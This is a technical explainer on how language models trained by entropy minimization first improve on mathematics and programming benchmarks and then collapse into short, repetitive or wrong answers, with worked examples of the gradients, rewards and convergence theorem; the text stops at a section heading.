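# How Language Models Degenerate Under Prolonged Entropy Minimization

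## What entropy minimization is and what it gains at first

Entropy minimization is a group of methods that make a language model more confident in its own outputs. The methods need questions but no correct answers, because they move probability towards words that already have high probability under the model, whether or not those words lead to a right answer. In 2025 several research groups found that this alone could raise a model's scores on mathematics and programming tests, in some cases about as much as training on tens of thousands of labelled problems. The improvement often does not last. In what researchers call collapse, further training makes the model still more confident while its answers become shorter or repetitive, less varied and more often wrong.

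### Next-token distributions and entropy

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 150,000 tokens in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, called the next-token distribution. The model then samples the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Because sampling is random, the same question can produce different chains of reasoning and different final answers.

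Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. The formula is H = −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only four tokens, the numbers 12, 13, 14 and 16, and after the words "the answer is" it gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 1.21. It would be 1.39 if all four were equally likely and zero if one of them had all the probability. If training shifts the probabilities to 0.9, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the entropy drops to 0.43. This change, known as sharpening, makes the most likely token even more likely, and it lowers the entropy by the same amount whether or not that token is the right answer.

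### Three ways to lower it

The variants that later work compares come from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, May 2025), which appeared at NeurIPS that year.

EM-FT is fine-tuning with a token-level loss. The model samples a response to an unlabelled question, the training program computes the entropy of the next-token distribution at every position, and gradient descent updates the weights to lower those entropies. The sampled text only supplies the positions. The loss is differentiable with respect to the weights, so each position contributes a gradient that directly makes the distribution more peaked.

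EM-RL has the same goal but uses reinforcement learning. The model samples several complete responses to a question, called rollouts, and each receives a single reward that is high when the model was confident throughout. Training then makes the better-rewarded rollouts more likely by moving the weights in the direction r(y) ∇ log π(y), where r(y) is the reward of the response y and π(y) is the probability that the model gives to the whole response. Agarwal and colleagues tried two rewards. The token-entropy reward is the negative of the total entropy across all positions in the response. The trajectory-entropy reward is the log-probability of the sampled response.

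EM-INF adjusts the logits at each step of generation to lower the entropy of the next-token distribution before the model samples a token. It does not update the weights, so nothing carries over from one response to the next.

A month earlier, *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) had used reinforcement learning to lower "semantic entropy", which measures the spread over groups of answers with the same meaning rather than over tokens. To guard against overconfidence, the method filtered out questions on which the answers had very low entropy.

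*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each rollout against other rollouts for the same question. It takes the rollout's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Suppose four rollouts earn −0.2, −0.4, −0.4 and −0.6. Their scores are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so training makes the first more likely and the last less likely. The scores would be the same if every reward were ten times smaller. Agarwal and colleagues ran EM-RL with a similar method, RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts and does not divide by the standard deviation.

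Training of this kind usually also includes a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. The penalty is the divergence between the model being trained and a frozen reference model, normally the one that training started from, and it is added to the loss with a weight β. A large β keeps the model close to the reference. Agarwal and colleagues set β to 0.001 and report that a penalty of this size does not affect the entropy minimization, so their models were nearly free to drift from the reference.

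### Four certainty rewards

Other groups proposed other measures of confidence. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, write four of them in the same form, as a confidence value computed at each position and averaged over the length of the response. In the table below, T is the number of tokens in the response, p is the next-token distribution at a position, V is the size of the vocabulary, and U is the uniform distribution, in which all tokens are equally likely. The last two columns apply each formula to one position of the toy example, before and after sharpening, assuming the model sampled the most likely token.

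| Reward | Formula | Before (0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125) | After (0.9, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(p) | −1.21 | −0.43 |
| Trajectory entropy | (1/T) Σ log p(sampled token) | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(U‖p), with KL(U‖p) = −log V − (1/V) Σ log p(v) | 0.17 | 1.24 |
| Probability disparity | (1/T) Σ [p(most likely token) − p(second most likely token)] | 0.25 | 0.85 |

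All four rise as the distribution sharpens, but they respond to different parts of it. Trajectory entropy is the only one that depends on the draw. If the model had sampled 13 instead of 12, the reward at that position would have been −1.39 before sharpening and −3.00 after it, so a sharpened model pays more for an unusual choice. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, and most of a real vocabulary is wildly improbable at any given position. Its value therefore depends largely on how close to zero those improbable tokens are, and it has no upper limit, whereas the two entropy rewards stop at zero and disparity stops at one. (Jin and colleagues print the expansion of the self-certainty formula with its sign reversed; the table has the correct version.)

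Another difference is that the EM-RL rewards of Agarwal and colleagues are sums over the response, while the four in the table are averages. Every term in those sums is zero or negative, so a response can improve its total by being shorter. Averaging removes that direct advantage.

### The assumption behind the rewards

All of these papers explain the gain in accuracy by assuming that the starting model is more often right when it is confident. If that holds, a low-entropy rollout is more likely than other rollouts to contain a correct solution, so rewarding confidence works as a rough substitute for checking the answer.

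The assumption is much older than these language models. Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, trained classifiers on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, with a term that rewarded confident predictions on the unlabelled examples. They argued that unlabelled examples help mostly when the classes overlap little. On a data set they built that violated this condition, their tuning procedure used labels to set the weight of the entropy term close to zero, and the classifier was not harmed. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, adapted trained image classifiers without labels. They lowered the entropy of the predictions on new, corrupted images by changing less than 1% of the parameters. On a standard set of corrupted photographs, the error fell to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for a baseline that only recomputed normalization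 statistics. When the new data differed too much from the training data, the method increased the error. For a classifier trained on handwritten digits and applied to photographs of house numbers, the error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

For language models, the evidence on the assumption is mixed. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only a weak correlation between entropy on a prompt and accuracy in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model trained by GRPO with answer checking. This suggests that confidence is only a rough guide to accuracy, but it doesn't settle the matter for EM-RL, which compares rollouts for the same question and so doesn't have to distinguish hard questions from easy ones.

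### The first gains

Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 mathematics questions and a related model, Eurus-2-7B-SFT, on 25,000 programming questions, both without the answers. For comparison, they ran GRPO and RLOO on the same questions with the answers. The mathematics column below averages five benchmarks, which range in difficulty from the fairly easy MATH-500 to the AIME competition, and the programming column averages LeetCode and LiveCodeBench. All figures are percentages of problems solved on the first attempt.

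| Method | Correct answers in the training signal? | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| EM-FT | No | 40.2 | 22.8 |
| EM-RL, trajectory reward | No | 41.6 | 26.4 |
| EM-RL, token reward | No | 42.9 | 27.0 |
| GRPO | Yes | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| RLOO | Yes | 43.9 | 27.5 |

The gains on mathematics are large, and EM-RL with the token reward scores between the two methods trained with the correct answers. A majority-vote method, which rewards a rollout for agreeing with the other rollouts, reached 40.7 on the same questions. EM-FT does nearly as well with about a thirteenth of the compute, because it sampled one response per question instead of four and ran for fewer steps. Its results on programming are much weaker. It gained about two points on LeetCode and lost about one on LiveCodeBench, where the problems are recent and, the paper suggests, less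 like the model's original training data.

EM-INF, which involves no training, produced smaller improvements. It raised the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 40.5 to 42.0 on the five mathematics benchmarks. It drew attention for its result on SciCode, a set of research programming problems, where it raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 4.6% to 10.7% on the full problems, above the 9.2% of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The test set has 65 such problems, so the model went from solving three to solving seven, while GPT-4o solved six.

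Within weeks, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a token-level loss for 10 steps on a single question, about the pressure of wind on a sail. The model's average score over six benchmarks of mathematics, logic and programming rose from 29.2 to 51.1, a gain of 21.9 points (the paper's table prints 24.9). Its MATH-500 score rose from 53.0 to 78.8. The new average equals that of OpenReasoner-Zero-7B, which other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on 129,000 examples. Training on multiple questions with the same method raised the average only to 43.0.

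Ten training steps on one question cannot teach a model much mathematics. Gao and colleagues conclude that the procedure reshapes the model's distribution without adding knowledge, and Agarwal and colleagues likewise attribute the gains to abilities the model acquired in its original training. The sail problem illustrates the same point. Its listed solution is 12.8, while the correct value is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7. The loss never used the listed solution, so the error could not affect training.

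These results depend partly on correct answers, even though the training signal contains none. Agarwal and colleagues decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on a validation set, and they stopped at 40 steps for EM-FT and 100 for EM-RL. Gao and colleagues used an answer key to pick their question, looking for one that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. They trained 13,440 models and report that the average score could differ by a factor of two between runs with identical settings, depending on the random seed. They also preferred a sampling temperature (a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw) at which results varied more, because a high peak score was then more likely. The 51.1 is therefore better read as a score the method can reach than as the score to expect from a single run. The two groups also measured different starting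 scores for the untrained model on MATH-500, 53.0 for Gao and colleagues and 43.8 for Agarwal and colleagues.

A bigger caveat is that the gains depend on the model. On Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, one-shot training raised the average only from 23.6 to 24.3 according to the paper's text, or from 32.0 to 33.1 according to its table, which covers all six benchmarks. In the table, the MATH-500 score fell from 49.0 to 42.6, but a jump on a smaller competition set offset this. Agarwal and colleagues saw much the same with the instruction-tuned version of that model. Averaged over the five mathematics benchmarks, their three training runs gained at most one point, while RLOO with the answers gained six. They attribute this to Llama lacking some of the reasoning habits that Qwen has from the start, which makes its confidence a poor guide to correctness. They also tested the model on predicting a person's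 values from that person's earlier statements, a task where they expected confidence to be useless, and accuracy rose from 65.9% to at most 66.3%.

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), which uses the token-entropy reward, reports consistent improvement on Mistral and Llama models as well as Qwen. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), the source of the self-certainty reward, reports results that match GRPO on mathematics and sometimes beat it on other kinds of task. Jin and colleagues found an early gain in programming too. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on programming problems, with 16 rollouts per question and no KL penalty. With the token-entropy reward, the model solved 16.6% of LiveCodeBench problems at step 30, slightly more than the 15.4% that GRPO reached at step 100 using real test cases to check the programs.

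The initial improvement is real, at least on models that are already good at the task, and several groups have found it independently. But nearly every figure above describes a model at or near its best. Agarwal and colleagues used validation accuracy to decide when to stop, and Gao and colleagues stopped at step 10, after which their scores declined. By 2026, researchers were studying how long the gains last. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) has a section titled "Early Success, Later Collapse", and *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) examines whether rewarding average self-certainty produces lasting improvements. Entropy can keep falling long after accuracy has stopped rising.

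## Why the objective keeps pushing after accuracy has peaked

An entropy objective contains no term for correctness, so it does not change when accuracy peaks. The mathematics of a single update shows why training keeps lowering entropy until it is close to zero, but is not enough to explain why accuracy first rises and then falls, sometimes below its starting value.

### The gradient of entropy

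Write z_j for the logit of token j and p_j for its probability. Raising z_j slightly raises p_j and lowers every other probability. The derivative of p_i with respect to z_j is p_j(1 − p_j) if i and j are the same token and −p_i p_j if they are not. Substituting this into H = −Σ p log p gives

∂H/∂z_j = −p_j(log p_j + 1) + p_j Σ p_i(log p_i + 1) = −p_j(log p_j + H).

The last step uses Σ p = 1 and Σ p log p = −H. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) derives the same formula. Gradient descent moves each logit against its derivative, so one step with learning rate η changes logit j by η p_j(log p_j + H).

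Suppose a model chooses between three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.898 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). The table shows one step with η = 1.

| Token | Probability before | log p + H | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | +0.387 | +0.232 | 0.677 |
| B | 0.300 | −0.306 | −0.092 | 0.245 |
| C | 0.100 | −1.405 | −0.140 | 0.078 |

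The entropy falls to 0.807. If B is the right continuation, the step has made the model worse.

*STARE* (2026) writes the formula in terms of surprisal, which makes it easy to see which logits rise. The surprisal of a token is −log p_j, which is large for unlikely tokens, and the entropy is the average surprisal. A token's logit rises if its surprisal is below average, which in the example means a probability above 0.41. The most likely token has the lowest surprisal, so its logit never falls. Its logit also increases the most, so its probability rises too, unless all the tokens are equally likely or one token already has all the probability. The gradient is zero in both cases.

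The factor p_j in front of the bracket keeps the logits of very unlikely tokens from changing much. At the same entropy, a token with a probability of 0.001 would lose only about 0.006 from its logit. *Properties of Minimizing Entropy* (2021) analyses the case without a softmax, where each step adjusts the probability masses directly and the smallest mass falls fastest. In a language model, very unlikely tokens lose probability mostly because the leading token's logit rises.

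Training changes the logits through the weights, which are shared across all positions and questions. The formula gives the direction in which the objective pushes the logits at one position, but how they actually change also depends on the pushes from all the other positions in the batch.

### What each method can change

A model's weights affect the average entropy of its responses in two ways. They determine how spread out the next-token distribution is at each position, and they determine which responses the model writes, and so which positions come up. EM-FT differentiates the entropy with the sampled text held fixed, so it lowers entropy only by making these distributions less spread out. EM-RL with the token-entropy reward lowers it by changing which responses the model writes, because its update makes high-reward responses more likely.

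A model might begin a solution with either of two openings, each with probability 0.5. The next token has an entropy of 0.2 after the first opening and 1.2 after the second. EM-FT lowers both entropies but does not directly change the choice of opening, because the entropy gradient is zero when the two are equally likely. EM-RL sums the entropy along each response and uses the negative of that sum as the reward. Including 0.69 for the opening, the first response gets a reward of −0.89 and the second −1.89, so training makes the first opening more common.

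A sequence-level reward can therefore favour a style of writing as well as an answer. It reinforces any prefix that leads to predictable text, and repetitive text is very predictable. EM-FT never compares one sequence with another, but its later responses come from a model it has already sharpened, so it can also drift towards repetitive text, though more slowly.

### Why the updates need not fade

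The raw entropy gradient weakens as a model becomes more certain. With only two possible tokens, a gradient step changes the leading token's logit by η p(1 − p) log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the token's probability and η is the learning rate. With η = 1, the change is 0.198 at a probability of 0.9, 0.045 at 0.99 and 0.007 at 0.999. This shrinking gradient slows further training on a token-level loss, but the usual optimizer, Adam, partly offsets the effect by dividing each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size.

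With GRPO, updates shrink even less as the rewards converge, because dividing by the group's standard deviation makes its scores independent of the scale of the rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes this as magnifying very small differences to values of order one, which helps when the rewards are reliable and does harm when they are noisy and close together. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related bound, in which the noise in the update for a question is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. A nearly certain model produces noisy, closely spaced rewards, because its rollouts all have very low entropy and the remaining differences between them may have little to do with the quality of the reasoning.

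The size of a reward can matter very little. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), language-model agents received a small additional reward for predicting what they would observe next. The experimenters varied the weight of this reward tenfold, but the scores after normalization were about equally large at every weight, and training collapsed each time.

Two things limit this effect. First, implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, so the scores do shrink once the spread is comparable to that constant. Second, the division restores only one of the two factors in the update. The other factor is ∇ log π(y), and where the model is almost certain of the next token, that token contributes almost nothing to it. Large updates must therefore come from positions where the model is still uncertain, or from an unlikely token that happens to be sampled.

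The majority-vote reward gives a rollout 1 if it agrees with the most frequent answer and 0 otherwise. If seven of eight rollouts agree, each of the seven gets a score of about +0.38 and the other gets −2.65. If all eight agree, every score is zero and, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out for groups of this kind, the question provides no reward signal. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with such binary rewards the size of GRPO's update matches the disagreement within the group. Entropy rewards do not reach a similar stopping point, because two different responses hardly ever have exactly the same average entropy.

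### The convergence theorem

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, which He, Zuo and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, contains a theorem about where this process ends. The proof covers the majority-vote reward. It starts from a standard result about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β. If the reward r(y) stays fixed and training runs until it can improve no further, the best possible model is

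π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π_ref is the reference model and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. With a majority-vote reward, exp(r/β) is e^(1/β) for responses that end in the majority answer and 1 for all others. Let m be the total probability of the responses that end in the majority answer. One fully optimized update multiplies the odds, m/(1 − m), by e^(1/β).

With β = 1 and a starting mass of 0.4, the odds are 2 to 3, or 0.667. Multiplying by e gives 1.81, which corresponds to a mass of 0.64. Repeating the update, with each updated model as the new reference, raises the mass to 0.83, then 0.93, then 0.97. An answer that the model originally gave in fewer than half of its responses now has nearly all the probability.

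The theorem generalizes this example. If the majority answer stays the same throughout training and its mass increases at every step, the mass converges geometrically to 1, with its distance from 1 shrinking by a factor of e^(−1/β) per step. In the limit, the model gives only the initial majority answer. The relative probabilities of the responses leading to that answer don't change.

### How much the theorem establishes

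A mass that rises at every step does not have to converge to 1. It could go from 0.4 to 0.5, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, with each increase half the size of the last, and never pass 0.6. This sequence satisfies both assumptions of the theorem as stated but contradicts its conclusion. The proof in the appendix makes the stronger assumption that every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the fully optimized model. Under that assumption, the mass does converge to 1.

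The stated rate also holds only when every update is fully optimized and the error is already small. In the example, the error falls from 0.6 to 0.36 in the first step, a factor of 0.59, and the factor only gradually approaches e^(−1), or 0.37. An inequality in the appendix uses the final rate from the start, so it fails for the early steps, but a weaker bound is enough to repair the proof. Real updates are much smaller than fully optimized ones. If each one covered a tenth of the full distance, the error would shrink by about 6% per step near the end instead of 63%.

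A bigger issue is that the calculation replaces the reference model with the current model after every update, so β limits the size of each step but doesn't tie the model to its starting point. Training normally keeps the reference fixed. The fully optimized model is then the same at every iteration, as long as the majority answer doesn't change, and in the example the mass stops at 0.64.

This stopping point offers little protection in practice because the usual KL penalties are far weaker. With β = 0.1 the mass would stop at 0.9999, and Agarwal and colleagues used β = 0.001. He and colleagues trained with no KL penalty by default, so the theorem is an idealization of their own experiments. GRPO weakens the penalty further. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) explains that GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation but leaves the KL penalty undivided,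 so the penalty counts for less and less as the model concentrates on one answer. In the example with β = 1, adding this division with a very large group removes the stop at 0.64, and the mass goes to 1 even with a fixed reference.

Whether the majority answer stays the same, as assumed, depends on the number of rollouts. He and colleagues checked this on four single problems with 1,024 rollouts per step. The leading answer never changed, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to above 98% within 50 steps. Their ordinary training, however, used only eight rollouts. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.55 and another with 0.45, the less likely answer wins a vote of eight about 26% of the time and ties about as often. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026), which studies majority voting with sampled updates, cites earlier work showing that sampling noise can make a model settle on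 a worse option that it would have avoided with exact gradients. This noise makes the winning answer less predictable, but it doesn't prevent one answer from winning.

Hwang and Hwang reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They model training on one question as a continuous flow of the logits. The reward is the probability that another sample agrees, and an additional term pulls the model towards giving all n answers equally often. If the weight of that term is below 1/n, almost every starting distribution ends up concentrated on its initially most likely answer. Their result assumes exact gradients but, unlike the theorem of He and colleagues, allows for a force that opposes collapse.

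The argument is weaker when extended to other rewards. He and colleagues express nearly all of them as cross-entropies between the model's distribution and some target, then argue that a more probable response always earns a higher reward, so training widens the gap in probability. They call this a proof sketch, and its premise about rewards isn't always true. The length-averaged trajectory-entropy reward can be higher for a less probable response. For example, a two-token response with a probability of 0.5 for each token has a total probability of 0.25 and an average log-probability of −0.69. A ten-token response with 0.8 for each token has a lower total probability, 0.11, but a higher average, −0.22, so it earns the higher reward. The token-entropy reward is also an exception, because two responses that differ only in their last token earn exactly the same reward, however different their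 probabilities.

Self-certainty falls outside the sketch, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that the derivative of self-certainty with respect to logit j is p_j − 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size. Increasing self-certainty directly therefore raises the logit of every token that is more likely than average and lowers the rest. For the three-token example, the derivatives are +0.267, −0.033 and −0.233. Unlike the entropy gradient, this gradient doesn't vanish as the model nears certainty. The proof assumes that training can adjust every logit independently, which isn't true of a neural network, but it does establish that increasing self-certainty pushes towards lower entropy.

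The theorem gives good reasons to expect that a model trained on majority-vote rewards will become nearly deterministic on a question it keeps training on. It doesn't predict how many steps this takes, and the argument is only suggestive for entropy rewards.

### Why accuracy rises and then falls

The model's convergence to its initial majority answers explains the rise in accuracy quite well. Suppose a model answers three questions, each with two possible answers, and gives the right one with probabilities 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4. Its average accuracy is 60%. Two fully optimized updates with β = 1 raise it to 64% and then 66%, and it approaches 67% as the model becomes certain of two right answers and one wrong one.

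If each question sharpened independently, accuracy would settle at that of the initial majority vote, which for a reasonably good model is higher than the accuracy of a single response. Accuracy could dip along the way because some questions sharpen sooner than others, but the model would not normally end up worse than it began.

The theorem doesn't account for all questions sharing the same weights. In a deliberately extreme test, He and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 questions once, then made 1,024 updates on those same responses. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum of 1.0, as the formula predicts, but accuracy on three competition benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023) dropped to zero. Most models can solve at least some of those problems by majority vote, so sharpening the answers to each question separately can't explain a score of zero. The training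 must have damaged something that the model used on all the problems.

### Format and transitional words

Zhang and colleagues propose an explanation for why accuracy first rises and then falls. They trained several small Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per question, a KL penalty of 0.005 and three rewards. With self-certainty as the reward, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B's MATH-500 score rose from 52.4% to 58.3% in 20 steps, then fell to 45.4% by step 80.

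To count as correct, a response had to put its final answer in a box. The researchers separated the responses by whether the answer was right and whether the format was, with these results for Qwen2.5-3B:

| Training step | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 | 205 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 | 206 |
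| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 | 235 |

(The paper prints the last two totals for step 40 the other way round and quotes the lower figure in its text. The individual counts add up to 261 right answers, which also matches the reported score of 52.6%.)

In the first 20 steps, the score improved by 28 problems while the number of right answers fell from 291 to 289, so all of the improvement came from better formatting. By step 40, the model had lost 28 right answers, and there were no formatting errors left to fix that could offset the loss.

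The format errors come largely from responses that never finish. In one example, an untrained Qwen3-1.7B needed about 2,800 tokens to find the remainder of a tenth-degree polynomial divided by x² − 1. It found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, and checked it at two points. It then began reconsidering whether to write the answer as 3 − 13x, and reached the length limit before boxing anything. After 40 steps of training with the token-entropy reward, the model gave a short solution and boxed the right answer. After 80 steps, it simplified the polynomial correctly but added the x terms incorrectly, and boxed −5x + 3 without checking it.

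Zhang and colleagues attribute the later drop in accuracy to the disappearance of what they call transitional words. They list 14, including "but", "wait", "however", "suppose", "check" and "alternatively". These words often appear where the model has several plausible ways to continue, which is also where the entropy gradient is strong. Token B in the example above could be "wait", with a probability of 0.3 against 0.6 for an ordinary continuation. A single large step lowers it to 0.24. A few such changes help a model that checks its work too much, but with more of them the model sticks to its first idea even when that idea is wrong.

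Direct counts support the format half of this account, at least for this one model, but the evidence for the other half is weaker. In Qwen3-1.7B, the frequency of transitional words fell steadily from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps. In Qwen2.5-3B, it fell from 0.007 to 0.004 in the first 20 steps, while the score was improving, and changed little after that. In Qwen3-4B, it fell from 0.053 to 0.044 in 20 steps and then stayed flat, yet over the next 60 steps the model's score dropped from 57.1% to 52.2% on MATH-500 and from 53.8% to 38.5% on AIME 2025. Losing these words therefore can't be the whole cause of that decline. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test whether restoring the words improved accuracy, so their loss may be a symptom of some broader change.

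Not every model declined. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, which had much more mathematics in its earlier training, rose from 53.2% to 67.0% on MATH-500 when trained with self-certainty, and was still improving when the experiment ended at step 80. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model with strong knowledge of a subject needs fewer transitional words to reason well. Another possible explanation is that its accuracy would have peaked later if training had continued.

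### The objection about starting entropy

Zhang and colleagues also claim that a model's starting entropy determines whether it can improve. They averaged the weights of a base model, which has had only its original training, with those of its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Mixtures with a starting entropy of at least 0.489 improved considerably under self-certainty, while a mixture at 0.436 and the instruction-tuned model at 0.377 hardly improved. This fits the format account, since instruction-tuned models can already format their answers.

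He et al. object that high starting entropy doesn't protect a model. They trained two pairs of models with the majority-vote reward and measured reward accuracy, or how often that reward matched the correct one. In the Qwen pair, the base model started with higher entropy, but its reward accuracy was close to zero by step 200. The other model, fine-tuned on worked reasoning, stayed above 0.8 throughout. In the Llama pair, the base model failed by step 40, while its fine-tuned counterpart improved at first and collapsed later. If high entropy protected a model, the base models should have lasted longer. They conclude that entropy is a consequence of sharpening, and that the outcome depends on how well the model's initial confidence matches correctness.

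The objection is persuasive against using starting entropy to predict how long a model lasts, but it is less damaging to the rest of the account because the two groups measured different things. Zhang and colleagues measured how much a model gains in its first 80 steps, while He and colleagues measured how long it lasts. A base model with poor formatting can gain the most at first and still fail soonest, because it has easy mistakes to correct but its majority answer is less reliable. The groups also used different rewards, and a model fine-tuned on long reasoning differs from one tuned to follow instructions. Neither the count of formatting errors nor the decline in transitional words depends on the claim about starting entropy.

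### An earlier case in image classifiers

Researchers saw the same rise and fall in image classifiers before anyone reported it in language models. *The Entropy Enigma* (Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) studied Tent, a method that adapts an image classifier by lowering the entropy of its predictions. Over runs of up to 50,000 steps on corrupted photographs, accuracy rose and then fell, and the turning point depended on the data.

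Their explanation concerns embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses internally to represent its inputs. In both phases, entropy minimization gathered the embeddings of the test images into tighter clusters in more than 98% of cases. In the first phase, the clusters stayed close to where the original training images of the same classes had been, and tighter clustering went with higher accuracy (a correlation of 0.70). In the second phase, the clusters drifted away from those positions, and accuracy fell further the more they drifted (a correlation of −0.79), because the classifier's final layer had learned to recognize each class at its original position.

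Press and colleagues also tested whether the gains come from reinforcing predictions that are already right. They removed every image the classifier had initially labelled correctly, about 45% of the set, and adapted the classifier to the rest. Accuracy on separate images still rose by 10.5 percentage points, compared with 12.4 when they left nothing out. Even after they removed every image whose correct label was among the classifier's top ten guesses, accuracy rose by 7.9 points.

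The classifiers improved almost as much when trained only on images they misclassified, presumably because the training reorganized the embeddings in a way that was useful for other images. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest argument for entropy minimization, that a model improves because it is usually right when it is confident. In language models, He and colleagues found a similar effect on a small scale when training on single problems that the model got wrong improved its answers to others.

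The comparison with classifiers is limited because a classifier chooses once from a fixed list of labels. It has no format to learn and no reasoning to cut short, and its outputs never become its next inputs. Zhang and colleagues tracked words and formats rather than embeddings, so their experiments don't establish that a language model drifts in the same way. The classifier results do show that lowering entropy for long enough can ruin a model even when it doesn't generate text. Language models can fail in additional ways because their outputs become part of their inputs.

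## Shrinking responses and repetition

Training can raise a language model's confidence by changing what it writes, and response length is one of the first things to change. In some experiments, responses shrank to about a tenth of their original length. In others, they became repetitive or ran to the maximum length. The outcome depends partly on how the reward combines the confidence values of individual tokens.

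### Products and sums favour short responses

The simplest confidence reward is the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities. No factor is greater than 1, so adding a token cannot raise the product. Suppose a model's tokens have an average log-probability of −0.1, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.9. A response of 100 tokens then has a probability of e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000. A response of 1,000 tokens has a probability of e^−100, even though the average log-probability per token is the same.

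GRPO's normalization changes the size of these rewards but keeps the preference for short text. If four rollouts have 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, the shortest one's reward is about 22,000 times the next largest, so the other three are practically zero by comparison. After normalization, the shortest gets a score of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If all four had around 1,000 tokens, their rewards would be far smaller than the constant that implementations add to the standard deviation, so every score would be close to zero. With a product reward, the model therefore learns mostly from questions that it sometimes answers briefly.

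Adding the log-probabilities gives the logarithm of the same product. The four rollouts now receive rewards of −10, −20, −30 and −40, and their scores are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The ranking is the same, but the score now falls steadily with length. The summed entropy reward in the original EM-RL experiments also favors shorter responses. A response of 100 tokens at 0.2 nats each receives −20, while one of 300 tokens at 0.1 nats each receives −30, even though the longer response has half the entropy per token.

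### Averages can push length either way

Dividing the total entropy by the response's length removes the direct advantage of shorter responses. If a response has T tokens with an average entropy of a, adding a token with entropy h changes the average by (h − a)/(T + 1). Adding a token with below-average entropy improves the reward, and so does removing one with above-average entropy.

A reward based on average entropy per token encourages padding. Take a response of 200 tokens with an average entropy of 0.30 nats. If the model follows it with 1,000 tokens of looping text at 0.01 nats, the average falls to (60 + 10)/1,200, or about 0.058 nats, roughly a fifth of its original value, even though the reasoning hasn't changed. Under a summed reward, the same padding would slightly lower the reward, because total entropy rises from 60 to 70 nats.

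Minimizing average entropy per token can shorten responses even though the formula has no length penalty. Suppose one response has 900 routine tokens at 0.05 nats each and 100 uncertain tokens at 1 nat each, for an average of 0.145 nats. Another response follows only the first idea and has 300 routine tokens and 5 uncertain ones, with the same entropy per token of each type. Its average is 0.066 nats, and it gets a higher reward because it leaves out nearly all of the uncertain tokens.

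Uncertain tokens often begin a new line of reasoning or a check. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Zhang, Cheng and Chu, 2026) sorts tokens into three groups by how their entropy changed during training. The lowest-entropy group contained mostly digits, operators and grammatical words, while the highest contained words such as "perhaps", "suppose" and "verify", including some of the transitional words discussed earlier. Dropping one of these words usually also removes the text that would have followed it, such as the routine arithmetic after "let me verify".

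A model ends its response by generating a special end token. Sharpening makes the model almost certain to stop after its final answer if the end token is already the most likely choice there, but makes it continue if another token is more likely. A model that repeats a sentence and has a 5% chance of stopping after each copy writes 20 copies on average, but at 0.1% it writes 1,000. A small initial difference in token probabilities could therefore determine whether a response is short or never ends, although this is a deduction from the entropy gradient, not an experimental result.

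Under entropy minimization, a response that reaches the length limit without giving an answer can still earn a high reward. The same response would earn nothing if the reward were based on checking answers.

### Why repeated text becomes more predictable

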